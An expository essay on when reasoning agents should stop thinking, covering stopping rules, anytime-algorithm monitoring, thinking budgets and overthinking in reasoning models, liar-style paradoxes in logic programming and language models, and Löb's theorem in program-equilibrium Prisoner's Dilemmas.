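### Looking only one step ahead

In this example, comparing each second's gain with the loss from delay was enough. This is the myopic rule, under which an agent continues only if the gain from the next step alone justifies the delay. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, proved that the rule is optimal if the expected gain per step never grows, the loss from delay per step never falls, and applying the rule takes negligible time.

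The myopic rule fails when an agent needs several steps to change its mind. Suppose an agent can book a flight worth 60 points, or a train worth 100 if it runs on the right day and still has seats, and nothing otherwise. Each condition independently has a probability of one half and takes 2 points' worth of time to check. Before any checks, the train is worth 25 on average. One favourable check raises that to 50, still below 60, so a single check can't change the choice, and an agent following the rule books the flight at once. An agent willing to make both checks gets 100 a quarter of the time and 60 otherwise, an average of 70. It can skip the second check if the first one fails, so checking takes 3 points' worth of time on average. That leaves 67 points, 7 more than booking the flight at once.

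Hay and colleagues proved that the myopic rule may stop too early but never too late, because whenever it calls for another computation, the ideal rule does too. They also propose a less short-sighted rule that considers series of computations, as long as each series concerns a single action. This rule would find the two checks on the train. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), it is more accurate than the myopic rule but much harder to scale up, and it doesn't apply directly to planning.

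Hay and colleagues show that an agent following an ideal stopping rule performs, on average, at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each computation. If knowing everything would improve the result by 10 points and each computation subtracts half a point, the average is at most 20. A single run can take far longer. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between an action that succeeds half the time and one whose unknown success rate is either one third or two thirds. It can simulate the uncertain action as often as it likes. When the penalty for each simulation is small, the agent should continue until successes and failures differ by two. From an even score, the next two simulations lead back to an even score with probability 4/9, so about three runs in 10,000 are still undecided after 20 simulations, and no number of simulations guarantees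 that the agent will have stopped.

### Monitoring an anytime algorithm

An agent can fix the running time before it starts, which works well if the algorithm improves at a predictable rate. Often it doesn't, and the agent can do better by checking its progress. Hansen and Zilberstein's method uses records of earlier runs to estimate how likely a solution of a given quality is to reach each other quality in the next time step. It then works backwards from the latest possible stopping time with the formula

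V(*q*, *t*) = max{U(*q*, *t*), E[V(*q*′, *t* + 1)]}

U(*q*, *t*) is the value of stopping at time *t* with a solution of quality *q*, including a penalty for the time spent so far. The other term is the average value of continuing for one more step, reaching some new quality *q*′, and making the best decision from there.

For example, suppose a robot has a route worth 60 points and can spend up to two more seconds improving it, losing 5 points for each second it uses. After the first second, the route has an even chance of being worth 64, and otherwise stays at 60. A route worth 64 has an even chance of reaching 100 in the next second, but a route still at 60 will not improve further.

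1. After one second with a route worth 64, stopping gives 64 − 5 = 59. Continuing gives an average of 82 − 10 = 72, so the robot should continue.
2. After one second with a route worth 60, stopping gives 55 and continuing gives 50, so the robot should stop.
3. At the start, stopping gives 60. Continuing leads to 72 or 55 with equal probability, an average of 63.5, so the robot should continue.

The myopic rule would stop at the start, because the first second adds only 2 points on average and costs 5.

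A computer can do these calculations in advance and store the decisions in a table, so the robot only has to look up the decision for its current time and quality. With 100 quality levels and 100 time steps, computing the table takes on the order of a million operations. If checking progress takes significant time or computation, a larger table can also specify how long to wait before the next check.

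The method needs a measure of quality that the agent can observe. If the agent finds a round trip of 250 kilometres, it can't tell from the length alone whether the trip is the shortest possible or more than twice as long as necessary. Designers also have to collect the statistics first. *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (2018) notes that this often means solving more than a thousand similar problems to completion, which may be impossible if the problems are intractable. The paper's alternative is to extrapolate from the progress of the current run. This did better than the older methods on several standard problems and on a mobile robot, but an agent that extrapolates can mistake a temporary plateau for the end of progress.

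### Deciding how long to decide

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. If an agent should think only as long as thinking is worthwhile, it seems it should first decide how long to spend on that decision, and before that, how long to spend on setting that limit. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, suspected in 1954 that this led to an endless regression. He later gave the example of a person who must bet money on a digit of π far past the decimal point. The standard theory requires the person to work out the digit, even if the work costs more than the prize.

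In *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), the economist John Conlisk calls the original problem P and writes F(P) for the problem of how much effort to spend on P. In the table above, P is finding the best answer and F(P) is finding the right number of seconds. F²(P) is the problem of how much effort to spend on F(P), and the regress continues from there. Conlisk asks why an agent that can't solve P perfectly should be able to solve F(P) perfectly, when F(P) is often more complicated.

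The objection is serious for a theory that explains all behaviour as the result of optimal choice. It is less serious for an actual program, which stalls on the regress only if its designer makes it finish every higher level before it acts. An ordinary program avoids the regress because it executes its top level without deliberating about it first.

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) defends the theory mathematically. He starts with the agent's possible actions and adds every way the agent could reduce its uncertainty about them. He then adds every way to reduce uncertainty about those options, and so on. Lipman proved that this process reaches a fixed point, a set of options to which another round adds nothing, though it may have to continue past an ordinary infinite sequence of rounds. The theorist uses the rounds to describe the agent's options, and the agent doesn't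 carry them out. Lipman then assumes that the agent picks the option it perceives as best. This shows that the theory can be consistent, but it doesn't give programmers a procedure to implement.

The simplest practical reply is to use a fixed rule at the top level that takes little computation. Conlisk advises economists to consider P and F(P) and ignore the rest, and quotes Leif Johansen's remark that "at some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds". The rule still has to be quick enough to apply, because time spent on metareasoning is no longer available for the problem itself. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) studies how to divide an agent's resources between the two. In the four-second example, suppose the agent checks after every second whether to continue, and each check takes a fifth of a second. Four checks reduce the net result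 from 73.75 to 69.75 points. An agent that always thought for three, four or five seconds without checking would do better. But a fixed rule provides no way to tell whether it suits the problem at hand, and this reply doesn't explain how to choose the rule.

An agent can also learn how long to think from experience. If it repeatedly faces similar problems, it can adjust its effort based on the results without solving F(P). Conlisk points out that this leads to the optimal effort only under delicate conditions. The problems must stay hard enough for the effort of thinking to matter, the same amount of effort must be right for all of them, and the learning process must converge. An agent that meets an unfamiliar kind of problem has only habits formed on other kinds, and learning from experience doesn't determine how much effort it should put into learning better ones.

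In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed judging an agent's whole program instead of each decision. Their starting point was that the usual standards of rationality are either unattainable or not very useful. A chess program may be certain to find the right move eventually and yet take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent that finds the ideal amount of thought for every decision would need metareasoning that is often harder than the decision itself. A bounded-optimal agent instead runs the program

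*l*_opt = argmax V(*l*, *M*, *E*)

where *l* ranges over all the programs that machine *M* can run, and V is how well the agent performs with that program in environment *E*. The time a program spends on metareasoning already counts, because it affects performance. The best program may therefore contain a crude stopping rule, as long as no other program for that machine does better overall. Russell and Subramanian showed how to construct such agents for a simple class of machines, with an automated mail sorter as their example.

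This removes the regress from the agent, but a designer still has to find the program, and *V* doesn't include the effort of that search. A designer with limited time therefore faces Conlisk's question again. The result also depends on *E*, so the best program for sorting letters may be a poor one for parcels. And because *V* measures overall performance, a bounded-optimal agent may still think far too long in rare cases.

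### Thinking budgets for reasoning models

A reasoning model also has to decide when to stop, because a longer chain of thought often improves the answer but takes more time and costs more money. Many models have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, that roughly controls how much they write before answering. A token budget is stricter because the software can end the reasoning at a set length and request an answer. Some models take the budget as an instruction. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes L1, which adds "Think for n tokens" to the prompt and trains the model to comply.

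These settings fix the allocation before the model starts, whereas early-exit methods monitor its progress. One such method, DEER, prompts the model for a trial answer when it writes a word such as "Wait", which often marks a change of direction, and stops the reasoning if the model's confidence in that answer is high. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that reasoning models are overconfident, especially about wrong answers, which is the main weakness of this approach. The paper's method asks the model whether its reasoning so far is enough to derive the answer.

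Researchers use "overthinking" to mean reasoning that continues after it stops being useful. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates verbose overthinking, which only wastes tokens, from harmful overthinking, which makes the answer worse. The verbose kind is common even on questions models can solve. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five models wrote between 41% and 52% of their reasoning tokens after they had settled on their final answer, mostly checking, rephrasing or rederiving it.

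In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a perfect stopping rule could save. They collected 16 chains of thought per question from six models, covering mathematics, science and programming. They cut each chain about every 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at each cut. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy first reached its maximum, and final accuracy was 9 percentage points below that maximum.

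They then calculated the best possible results for three ways of limiting thought, using the measured accuracy at every cut, which a real method wouldn't have. For comparison, full thinking reached 72.3%.

| What the ideal method chooses | Share of the full token budget needed to match full thinking | Highest accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whether to think at all, for each question | 71.4% | about 73% |
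| A token budget for each question | 35.0% | about 76% |
| A stopping point for each chain | 14.2% | about 81% |

The published methods that they tested, one of each type, all fell short of these limits.

Chance makes the limits look better than they are. A chain of average length has about 32 cuts. If a model had a 50% chance of answering correctly at each cut, the best one would typically show 12 correct answers out of 16, or 75%. The measured drop from the maximum to the end would then be about 25 points, even though the model's chance of answering correctly never changed. The effect is much smaller when a model is almost always right or almost always wrong. This may help explain why the measured drop was only 1.8 points on MATH500, a set of competition problems that the models mostly solve, but 17 points on difficult multiple-choice science questions, where an early guess can also be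 right by luck.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, avoid this problem by testing what happens when a model continues from a given point. They express the value of continuing as

Φ − π − λ·E[*K*]

Here π is the probability that the answer is correct if the model stops now, and Φ is the probability that it will be correct if the model continues to the end. E[*K*] is the expected further use of tokens or another resource, and λ is the penalty per unit. This is the value of computation again, with accuracy as the benefit. A monitor that predicts only whether the final answer will be right estimates Φ but not π, which isn't enough to decide whether to stop. For example, if two chains each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but their current answers have 75% and 25% chances of being correct, stopping now raises expected accuracy for the first chain and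 lowers it for the second.

The researchers took 379 reasoning chains in which a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model had reached the correct answer to a mathematics problem, and had the model continue each chain from that point in four separate runs. Continuing reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. For 348 of the chains, the model kept the right answer in all four runs, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

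They also explain that longer reasoning can look more harmful than it is because the model finishes easier problems early, leaving harder ones in the sample. Average accuracy among the chains still running fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, even though the chains that kept going improved by 8.5 points over the same range.

Stopping at the right moment would save many tokens but gain little accuracy. On 110 test chains, a perfect rule raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% and cut the average length from 2,808 tokens to 1,713, or 39%. A practical rule that stopped when trial answers agreed saved 42%, but accuracy fell to 65.5%. None of the 44 practical configurations tested on this model improved accuracy while using fewer tokens, and those that saved tokens lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 45.5 percentage points. The study covers only mathematics and models with up to 8 billion parameters,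 so larger models may stop more reliably.

A model's current answer can also be misleading. At 90 of the points, the researchers inserted a sentence into the reasoning that announced an error and gave a wrong answer. The model was right 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when it could continue reasoning, almost as often as without the insertion. An early-exit method that trusted the current answer would have stopped before the model could correct it.

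### Training models to think less

Developers can also train a model to write shorter chains of thought, usually by subtracting a penalty from its reward:

reward = 1 if correct, otherwise 0, minus λ × number of tokens

The factor λ again sets the penalty for each token, and if it is too high, training can reward a model for becoming less accurate. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model at λ = 0.005, so 200 tokens cancelled the reward for a correct answer. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the model's average response shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Its average reward still rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, because the reduction in the token penalty outweighed the loss of accuracy.

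Larger models can also lose accuracy this way. *Length Value Model* (2026) reports that a length penalty shortened a 30-billion-parameter model's average response on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 6,595 tokens to 5,599, a 15% reduction. Accuracy fell from 60% to 51.25%.

Training a model to reason more briefly doesn't have to make it less accurate. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), training with a penalty on total length reduced the average from 9,988 tokens to 5,146 and slightly raised accuracy. A penalty that adapted to individual reasoning steps reduced the average to 4,367 tokens and raised accuracy further. A static penalty on every step produced the shortest responses but substantially reduced accuracy on the hardest problems. A uniform penalty applies equally to a step that solves part of the problem and one that repeats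 earlier work. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes another remedy, which estimates a question's difficulty from several attempts and penalizes each token less on hard questions.

Besides choosing how long to continue a chain of thought, an agent can start a new attempt, check an earlier result or combine several results. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) adds an explicit step in which the agent reasons about what work to do next. With three leading models on four benchmarks, this agent did better than agents without the step in every comparison at the main budget settings. The agents had equal budgets, but the one with the extra step used more of its budget, so some of its advantage may come from doing more work rather than choosing it better.

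## Can a paradox freeze an AI?

In science fiction, a character sometimes defeats a robot by telling it "this statement is false". The robot tries to work out whether the statement is true, repeats "does not compute" and shuts down or explodes. This would work only if the robot used a procedure that doesn't end until it has an answer, had no way to detect the loop or interrupt it, and couldn't do anything else until the procedure finished.

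At least one real machine came close to freezing on a paradox. Gardner, in *Logic Machines and Diagrams* (1958), describes an electrical device by Theodore Kalin and William Burkhart that handled logic problems with up to twelve terms by running through combinations of true and false. Given certain paradoxes, it switched rapidly back and forth between true and false. In a 1947 letter to Burkhart, Kalin suggested that one of these paradoxes might be a version of Russell's paradox, and added that "it makes a hell of a racket". An electric buzzer works similarly. The current pulls a contact open, which cuts off the current and lets the contact close again.

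### The liar, the truth-teller and grounded sentences

The robot's sentence is a version of the liar paradox. If it is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true. A program that follows these steps alternates between true and false forever. The truth-teller, "this statement is true", can be called either true or false without contradiction, so nothing decides between them. A program that tries to look up the answer must first find out whether the statement is true, which is the question it started with, so it can run forever without meeting a contradiction.

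Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) describes a process that separates such sentences from harmless ones. At first, every sentence is undecided. The facts then settle the sentences that don't mention truth, such as "snow is white". That settles "'snow is white' is true", which settles sentences about that sentence, and so on. A sentence is grounded if it gets a truth value at some point in this process. The liar and the truth-teller never get one. Kripke calls only the liar paradoxical, because calling it either true or false leads to a contradiction.

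Sentences that refer to each other can still be grounded. In one of Kripke's examples, Dean says that all of Nixon's statements about Watergate are false, and Nixon says the same about Dean's. Suppose Dean has also made a true statement about Watergate. Nixon's claim is then false, whether or not Dean's claim about Nixon is true. If everything else Nixon has said about Watergate is also false, Dean's claim is true.

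In another example, Jones's only statement about Watergate is that most of Nixon's statements about it are false. This is normally easy to check. But suppose Nixon says, "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true," and his other statements about Watergate are evenly split between true and false. Jones's statement is now true if and only if it is false. Kripke concludes that no test of a sentence's form or meaning can filter out paradoxes in advance, because whether a sentence is paradoxical can depend on the facts. A robot therefore couldn't protect itself by refusing to consider suspicious sentences.

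The program could avoid freezing by using a better procedure. Kripke's process always ends for a finite set of statements, for the same reason the relaxed version of planning does, and the program can then report any undecided statements as ungrounded. It could also try every combination of true and false, which for six statements means only 64 combinations. It would find no consistent combination for the liar and two for the truth-teller.

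### Circular rules in logic programs

Software developers run into the same problem in logic programming, where a program consists of facts and rules. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, proves *p* from the rule "*p* if *q*" by first proving *q*. The rule "*p* if not *p*" corresponds to the liar. To apply it, ordinary Prolog must first check whether *p* holds, so it calls the same rule again and again until it runs out of memory or someone stops it. The rule "*p* if *p*", which corresponds to the truth-teller, also causes a loop.

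Circular rules can be useful. For example, a program might define a route from X to Y as a route from X to some town Z, followed by a road from Z to Y. The definition is correct, but ordinary Prolog can loop on it because it looks for a route in order to find a route. *Tabled execution (SLG resolution)*, a chapter of the manual for the widely used SWI-Prolog system, explains that tabling avoids this by storing answers and suspending a question that comes up again before it has been answered. With "*p* if *p*", the system suspends the second request for *p*, looks for another way to prove it, finds none and answers that *p* is false. Stored answers can become outdated if the facts change. Tabling, like a planner's check for repeated situations, also can't stop a search that keeps producing new questions, such as one that uses the rule "*p*(*n*) if *p*(*n* + 1)".

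Suspending a question isn't enough for the rule "*p* if not *p*", because if the system answered that *p* is false, the rule would make *p* true. The well-founded semantics, a theory of what logic programs mean, adds a third value, "undefined". *SLT-Resolution for the Well-Founded Semantics* describes an early method that gives this value to endless recursion through negation, but the method can loop forever, so it is mainly of theoretical interest. Systems with tabling can detect the cycle, set "not *p*" aside as an unresolved condition and finish.

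Answer-set programming instead looks for stable models. A set of facts is a stable model if the rules derive exactly that set when the program uses it to decide every "not". For "*p* if not *p*", there are two sets to try. If the set is empty, "not *p*" holds and the rule produces *p*, which isn't in the set. If the set contains *p*, the rule doesn't apply and nothing produces *p*. Neither set is stable, so the program has no stable model.

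The table also includes a pair of rules such as "job *p* runs if job *q* does not" and "job *q* runs if job *p* does not".

| Rules | Ordinary Prolog | Tabling with well-founded semantics | Answer-set programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* if not *p* | Endless recursion | *p* is undefined | No stable model |
| *p* if *p* | Endless recursion | *p* is false | One stable model, without *p* |
| *p* if not *q*; *q* if not *p* | Endless recursion | Both are undefined | Two stable models, one with *p* and one with *q* |

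A paradox can cause trouble even in a system that finishes. In answer-set programming, a single rule "*p* if not *p*" can leave a large program without any stable model, even if all the other rules are fine. The well-founded semantics limits the damage to *p* and whatever depends on it, but SWI-Prolog treats an undefined answer as a success unless the programmer checks for it. With the two job rules, for example, an instruction to print "hello" if *p* holds will print it. An agent built this way wouldn't freeze, but it might act on a condition it hadn't established.

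### When one contradiction proves everything

In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose an agent has recorded both that a backup is complete and that it is not. From the first statement, the agent can infer "the backup is complete or the disk may be erased", since an "or" statement is true if either part is. The second statement rules out the first part, so the agent concludes that the disk may be erased. It could prove the opposite in the same way. The danger is therefore that a classical reasoner can justify any action, rather than that it will stop.

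The liar sentence produces such a contradiction in a classical system that can state it and accepts that a sentence is true exactly when what it states holds. Designers can avoid this by leaving such a truth predicate out of the language. But errors in data can also create contradictions, so some systems use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything.

One kind of paraconsistent logic allows a statement to be both true and false. If "the backup is complete" is both, then "the backup is complete or the disk may be erased" is true, and so is "the backup is not complete". But "the disk may be erased" can still be false without also being true, so it doesn't follow from the other two statements. The drawback is that this pattern of inference is no longer valid in general, although people use it all the time. For example, an engineer who knows that the fault is in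 the router or the cable, and that it isn't in the router, will normally replace the cable.

### Why a language model doesn't hang on a paradox

A language model can continue a text without deciding whether a sentence in it is true. It produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. In a standard model, the amount of computation per token depends on the length of the text, not on whether it contains a paradox.

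*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites a 2023 proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal about transformers, the usual type of language model. They proved that in one pass, a transformer with suitably limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Every problem in this class can be solved by circuits that have a fixed number of layers and never send signals back. The model can repeat a line of reasoning only by writing more tokens, which software outside the model can count and cut off.

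Cut the Knot's *An Impossible Machine* discusses a question by the logician Raymond Smullyan that illustrates the difference: "Is no your answer to this question?" A model that answers "yes" is wrong because its answer wasn't "no", and one that answers "no" is wrong because it was. Anyone else can then correctly say whether the model answered "no". But the model can still write either word, or explain the problem, and then stop. The practical risks are a wrong answer and a very long one. LoopBench, a test of endless repetition in language models, includes some paradoxes.

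### Paradoxes that aren't there

Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, a study first posted in April 2026 and later revised, found that language models often report a contradiction where there is none. Bae's example has three statements:

- A: "B is true."
- B: "C is false."
- C: "A is false and B is true."

Only one of the eight combinations is consistent: A and B are true, and C is false. Kripke's process can't find it, because each statement's truth value depends on another that hasn't been settled. Guessing the values and then re-evaluating all three statements at once can fail too. If the first guess is that only B is true, re-evaluating makes all three true, then only A, then only B again. A machine that worked this way could cycle forever on a problem that has a solution.

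Bae tested whether models fail on such problems because the statements refer to one another or because following the references never settles the answer. The main test used 56 sets of four to six statements, and each set had exactly one solution. Every set had a grounded twin, which replaced enough references with "true" or "false" to break all the circles. In the example, B could become "true" and C could become "false and B is true". The first round then settles B and C, the second settles A, and the solution stays the same. Each set also had a constraint twin, which expressed the same conditions as logical formulas without mentioning truth.

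The prompt asked whether one statement was true, false, underdetermined (true in some solutions and false in others) or inconsistent (no solution). "Inconsistent" was always wrong for these 56 sets. Bae tested four open models at temperature zero, with up to 4,096 tokens per answer. The first three columns of figures show how often each model answered "inconsistent".

| Model | Circular | Grounded twin | Constraint twin | Correct on circular | Correct on grounded twin |
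|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 4% | 4% | 17% | 71% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 55% | 44% | 23% | 16% | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 8% | 4% | 30% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 1% | 5% | 64% | 98% |
| Average | 45% | 14% | 9% | 32% | 72% |

On average, the models reported a false contradiction 31.0 percentage points more often for the circular sets than for their grounded twins. The difference was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3.2-11B, which often called even the grounded twins inconsistent. The difference was about the same when the problems described registers that were on or off, so the word "true" doesn't explain it.

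Difficulty alone doesn't explain the false contradictions either. The models were right on only 18% of the constraint twins, a lower share than on the circular sets, but their most common mistake there was answering "underdetermined". Bae also checked whether the circular text was more unusual, by comparing it with grounded versions that were about equally predictable to each model. The gap was 37.1 points. This check adds only limited evidence, because in 159 of 171 cases the matched version was the grounded twin itself. But the circular prompts were more predictable per token than the twins for all four models, which is evidence against unfamiliar text causing the errors.

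Every circular set in the main test was also ungrounded, so that test can't show which of the two properties matters. To separate them, Bae used a smaller collection of self-referential sentences. "This sentence is true or snow is white" is grounded because the colour of snow determines whether it is true. Kripke gives "either this sentence or its negation is true" as an example of a sentence that is ungrounded even though it can only be true. The models called ungrounded sentences inconsistent 23.4 points more often than grounded ones with the same truth value. This supports Bae's view that unresolved dependence matters more than self-reference, but the evidence is weak because there were only 16 pairs of wordings, and the gap was much larger for false sentences (37.5 points) than for true ones (9.4).

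Bae also looked for the correct answer in the models' internal activations at the end of the question, before the models had written any reasoning. A simple linear measure could partly separate true from false answers for the grounded twins, but did no better than chance for the circular sets. It also did little better than chance for the constraint twins, which the models seldom called inconsistent, so its failure on the circular sets doesn't explain the false contradictions. According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier version of the study reported that the models' attention patterns collapsed on paradoxes. In the revised version, the paradoxes differed from the grounded twins by an average of only 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the direction of the difference varied between models.

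The models did not behave like the robot in the film. Across all the problems in the study, 4% of answers reached the token limit, most of them from Qwen, the most accurate model. Qwen gave no readable verdict on 16% of the circular sets, 1% of the grounded twins and 27% of the constraint twins. The constraint twins contain no paradox and no circular reference to truth, so a long search seems a likelier cause of the unfinished answers than paradox.

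The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Bae notes that reasoning models trained on similar puzzles may behave differently. The error could also be easy to miss in an ordinary test of paradoxes, because the models correctly answered "inconsistent" for 64% of the circular sets that had no solution. They gave the same answer for 43% of the sets that had one. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) found a similar reliance on familiar patterns with Moore's paradox, the oddity of asserting "it is raining, but I don't believe it is raining". The models largely recognised that such sentences are odd, but they applied a remembered rule about the paradox instead of working out what the speaker believed.

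For an agent that must follow rules that refer to one another, Bae suggests translating the rules into constraints and giving them to a separate solver. Rewriting the problem without using a solver would be a poor remedy, because models given the constraint versions reported fewer false contradictions but also recognised only 16% of the real ones, down from 64%.

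## What happens when an agent reasons about its own choices and proofs?

Two agents that try to predict each other can stall even without a paradox. Suppose two programs play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each reads the other's source code before choosing to cooperate or defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each program gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it loses 1 point and the other gets 3. Defecting earns one point more whatever the other program does, so two programs that ignore each other's code should both defect. They would do better if each cooperated with exactly those programs that cooperate back.

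A program could try to do this by running the other program and copying its action. But if both programs follow this rule, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on, and neither ever acts. It would be consistent for both to cooperate or for both to defect, and, as with the truth-teller sentence, nothing determines which.

The simplest remedy is for a program to cooperate if the other program's source code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that such a program defects against an equivalent program that is formatted differently.

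Levine also describes a remedy that keeps the simulation but gives each program a small chance of acting without it. For example, a program might cooperate outright 5% of the time and otherwise run its opponent and copy the result. If two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a 5% chance of being the last. The chain of simulations averages 20 levels, and fewer than 1% of chains exceed 100. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, the program loses a point in 5% of games.

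### Replacing simulation with a search for proofs

A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do. In a formal proof, every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, so a computer can check the proof. Because programs can be encoded as numbers, a system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can prove statements about what programs do.

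*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program called DUPOC(*k*), for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It checks whether any text of up to *k* characters proves that the opponent will cooperate with DUPOC(*k*). It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. The search always ends because there are finitely many such texts. An opponent can never exploit DUPOC if the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements.

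The limit on proof length can affect the outcome even in easy cases. The mirror-image program CUPOD(*k*), for "cooperate unless proof of defection", cooperates with a program that always defects if *k* is 10, because no proof fits into ten characters. If *k* is a billion, it finds a proof that the other program defects, so it defects too.

When DUPOC(*k*) plays against a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if *k* is large enough. This is hard to foresee because each copy cooperates only if it first proves that the other does. A proof would apparently have to contain a proof about a proof, and so on, which would not fit within any limit. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, around 95% predicted that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

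### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □φ stand for "φ has a proof in this system". For Peano arithmetic and similar systems, the theorem is:

If the system proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove □φ → φ only for statements φ that it already proves. This may be surprising, since □φ → φ only expresses confidence in the system's own proofs. If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that 0 = 1 has no proof, so the system is consistent. A consistent system doesn't prove 0 = 1, so it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

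*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the 2014 paper that first applied Löb's theorem to this game, used a program called FairBot, which searches for proofs with no limit on their length. Let C be the statement that two FairBots cooperate with each other. If C has a proof, each program will find the proof it needs and cooperate, so C is true. Peano arithmetic can establish this from the source code, so it proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem, it also proves C, and both programs cooperate.

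Critch and colleagues outline how the theorem's proof avoids the regress. For the two programs, it works as follows.

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate". Gödel's methods make this kind of self-reference possible.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Together, these two facts give a proof that both programs cooperate.
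3. A proof that they cooperate makes them cooperate. Therefore, if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. But this is just what Ψ states, so we have now proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.

The self-reference is inside a single sentence, so the proof has a finite length and needs no endless series of nested proofs.

A real program also needs a length limit. Andrew Critch gave a version of the theorem for this case in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Let *p*[*k*] be a statement about programs with limit *k*. Suppose the system proves that, for every *k* above some number, *p*[*k*] is true if it has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters. Then the system proves *p*[*k*] for every *k* above some threshold. The function *f* must grow faster than log *k*, because writing down the number *k* takes about log *k* characters.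 For two copies of DUPOC(*k*), *f*(*k*) is *k*.

Levine reports that in 2026 an AI model found a gap in the published proof, and that Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July. Duclaux and colleagues prove a bounded version for a specific extension of Peano arithmetic, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified it. They also prove that two copies of DUPOC cooperate above some threshold, but their argument doesn't give the threshold's value. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem.

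The search can also take far too long, since an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters. Critch and colleagues note that if programmers put the right proof first in the list, both programs would finish in a fraction of a second, but this helps only if someone has already found the proof. In general, such agents would need the kind of heuristic search that proof software uses.

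### Proving that a search has failed

The same argument that makes two DUPOCs cooperate makes two CUPODs defect. A proof of defection causes defection, so such a proof exists if the limit is high enough. Critch and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated. Duclaux and colleagues proved the conjecture for their system, which they designed so that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so the two programs must take opposite actions. Since no opponent can exploit DUPOC, it must be the one that defects.

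Other pairings remain unresolved because one program has to prove that the other's search will find nothing, which can be hard. For example, a program might search for a proof, of at most *k* characters, that it will defect, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. A sound system can't contain such a proof, because finding it would make the program cooperate, so the search fails and the program defects. But no proof within the same limit can show that the search fails and the program therefore defects, because the search would have found that proof.

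A system can always prove that a particular limited search fails by checking every text, but the proof may be longer than the limit. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of an opponent that uses a proof search to identify CUPOD and cooperates with everyone else. Against DUPOC, that search fails and the opponent cooperates. DUPOC will cooperate only if it finds a short enough proof that the opponent cooperates. Showing that DUPOC finds such a proof would settle an open problem about how briefly a system can prove that it contains no short contradiction.

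### Why an agent might take 5 dollars instead of 10

Löb's theorem can also mislead an agent that uses proofs to choose its own action. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill. It has access to its own source code and wants as much money as possible. Let A be the bill it takes and U the number of dollars it receives, and consider the statement S:

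(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)

Suppose the agent looks for a proof of S, takes the 5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the 10. The agent takes the 5, even though this rule seems safe, since the 10-dollar bill is obviously not worth 0 dollars.

1. If S has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the 5.
2. The agent then receives 5 dollars, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as well. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false.
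4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The proof system can establish this from the source code, so by Löb's theorem it proves S.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

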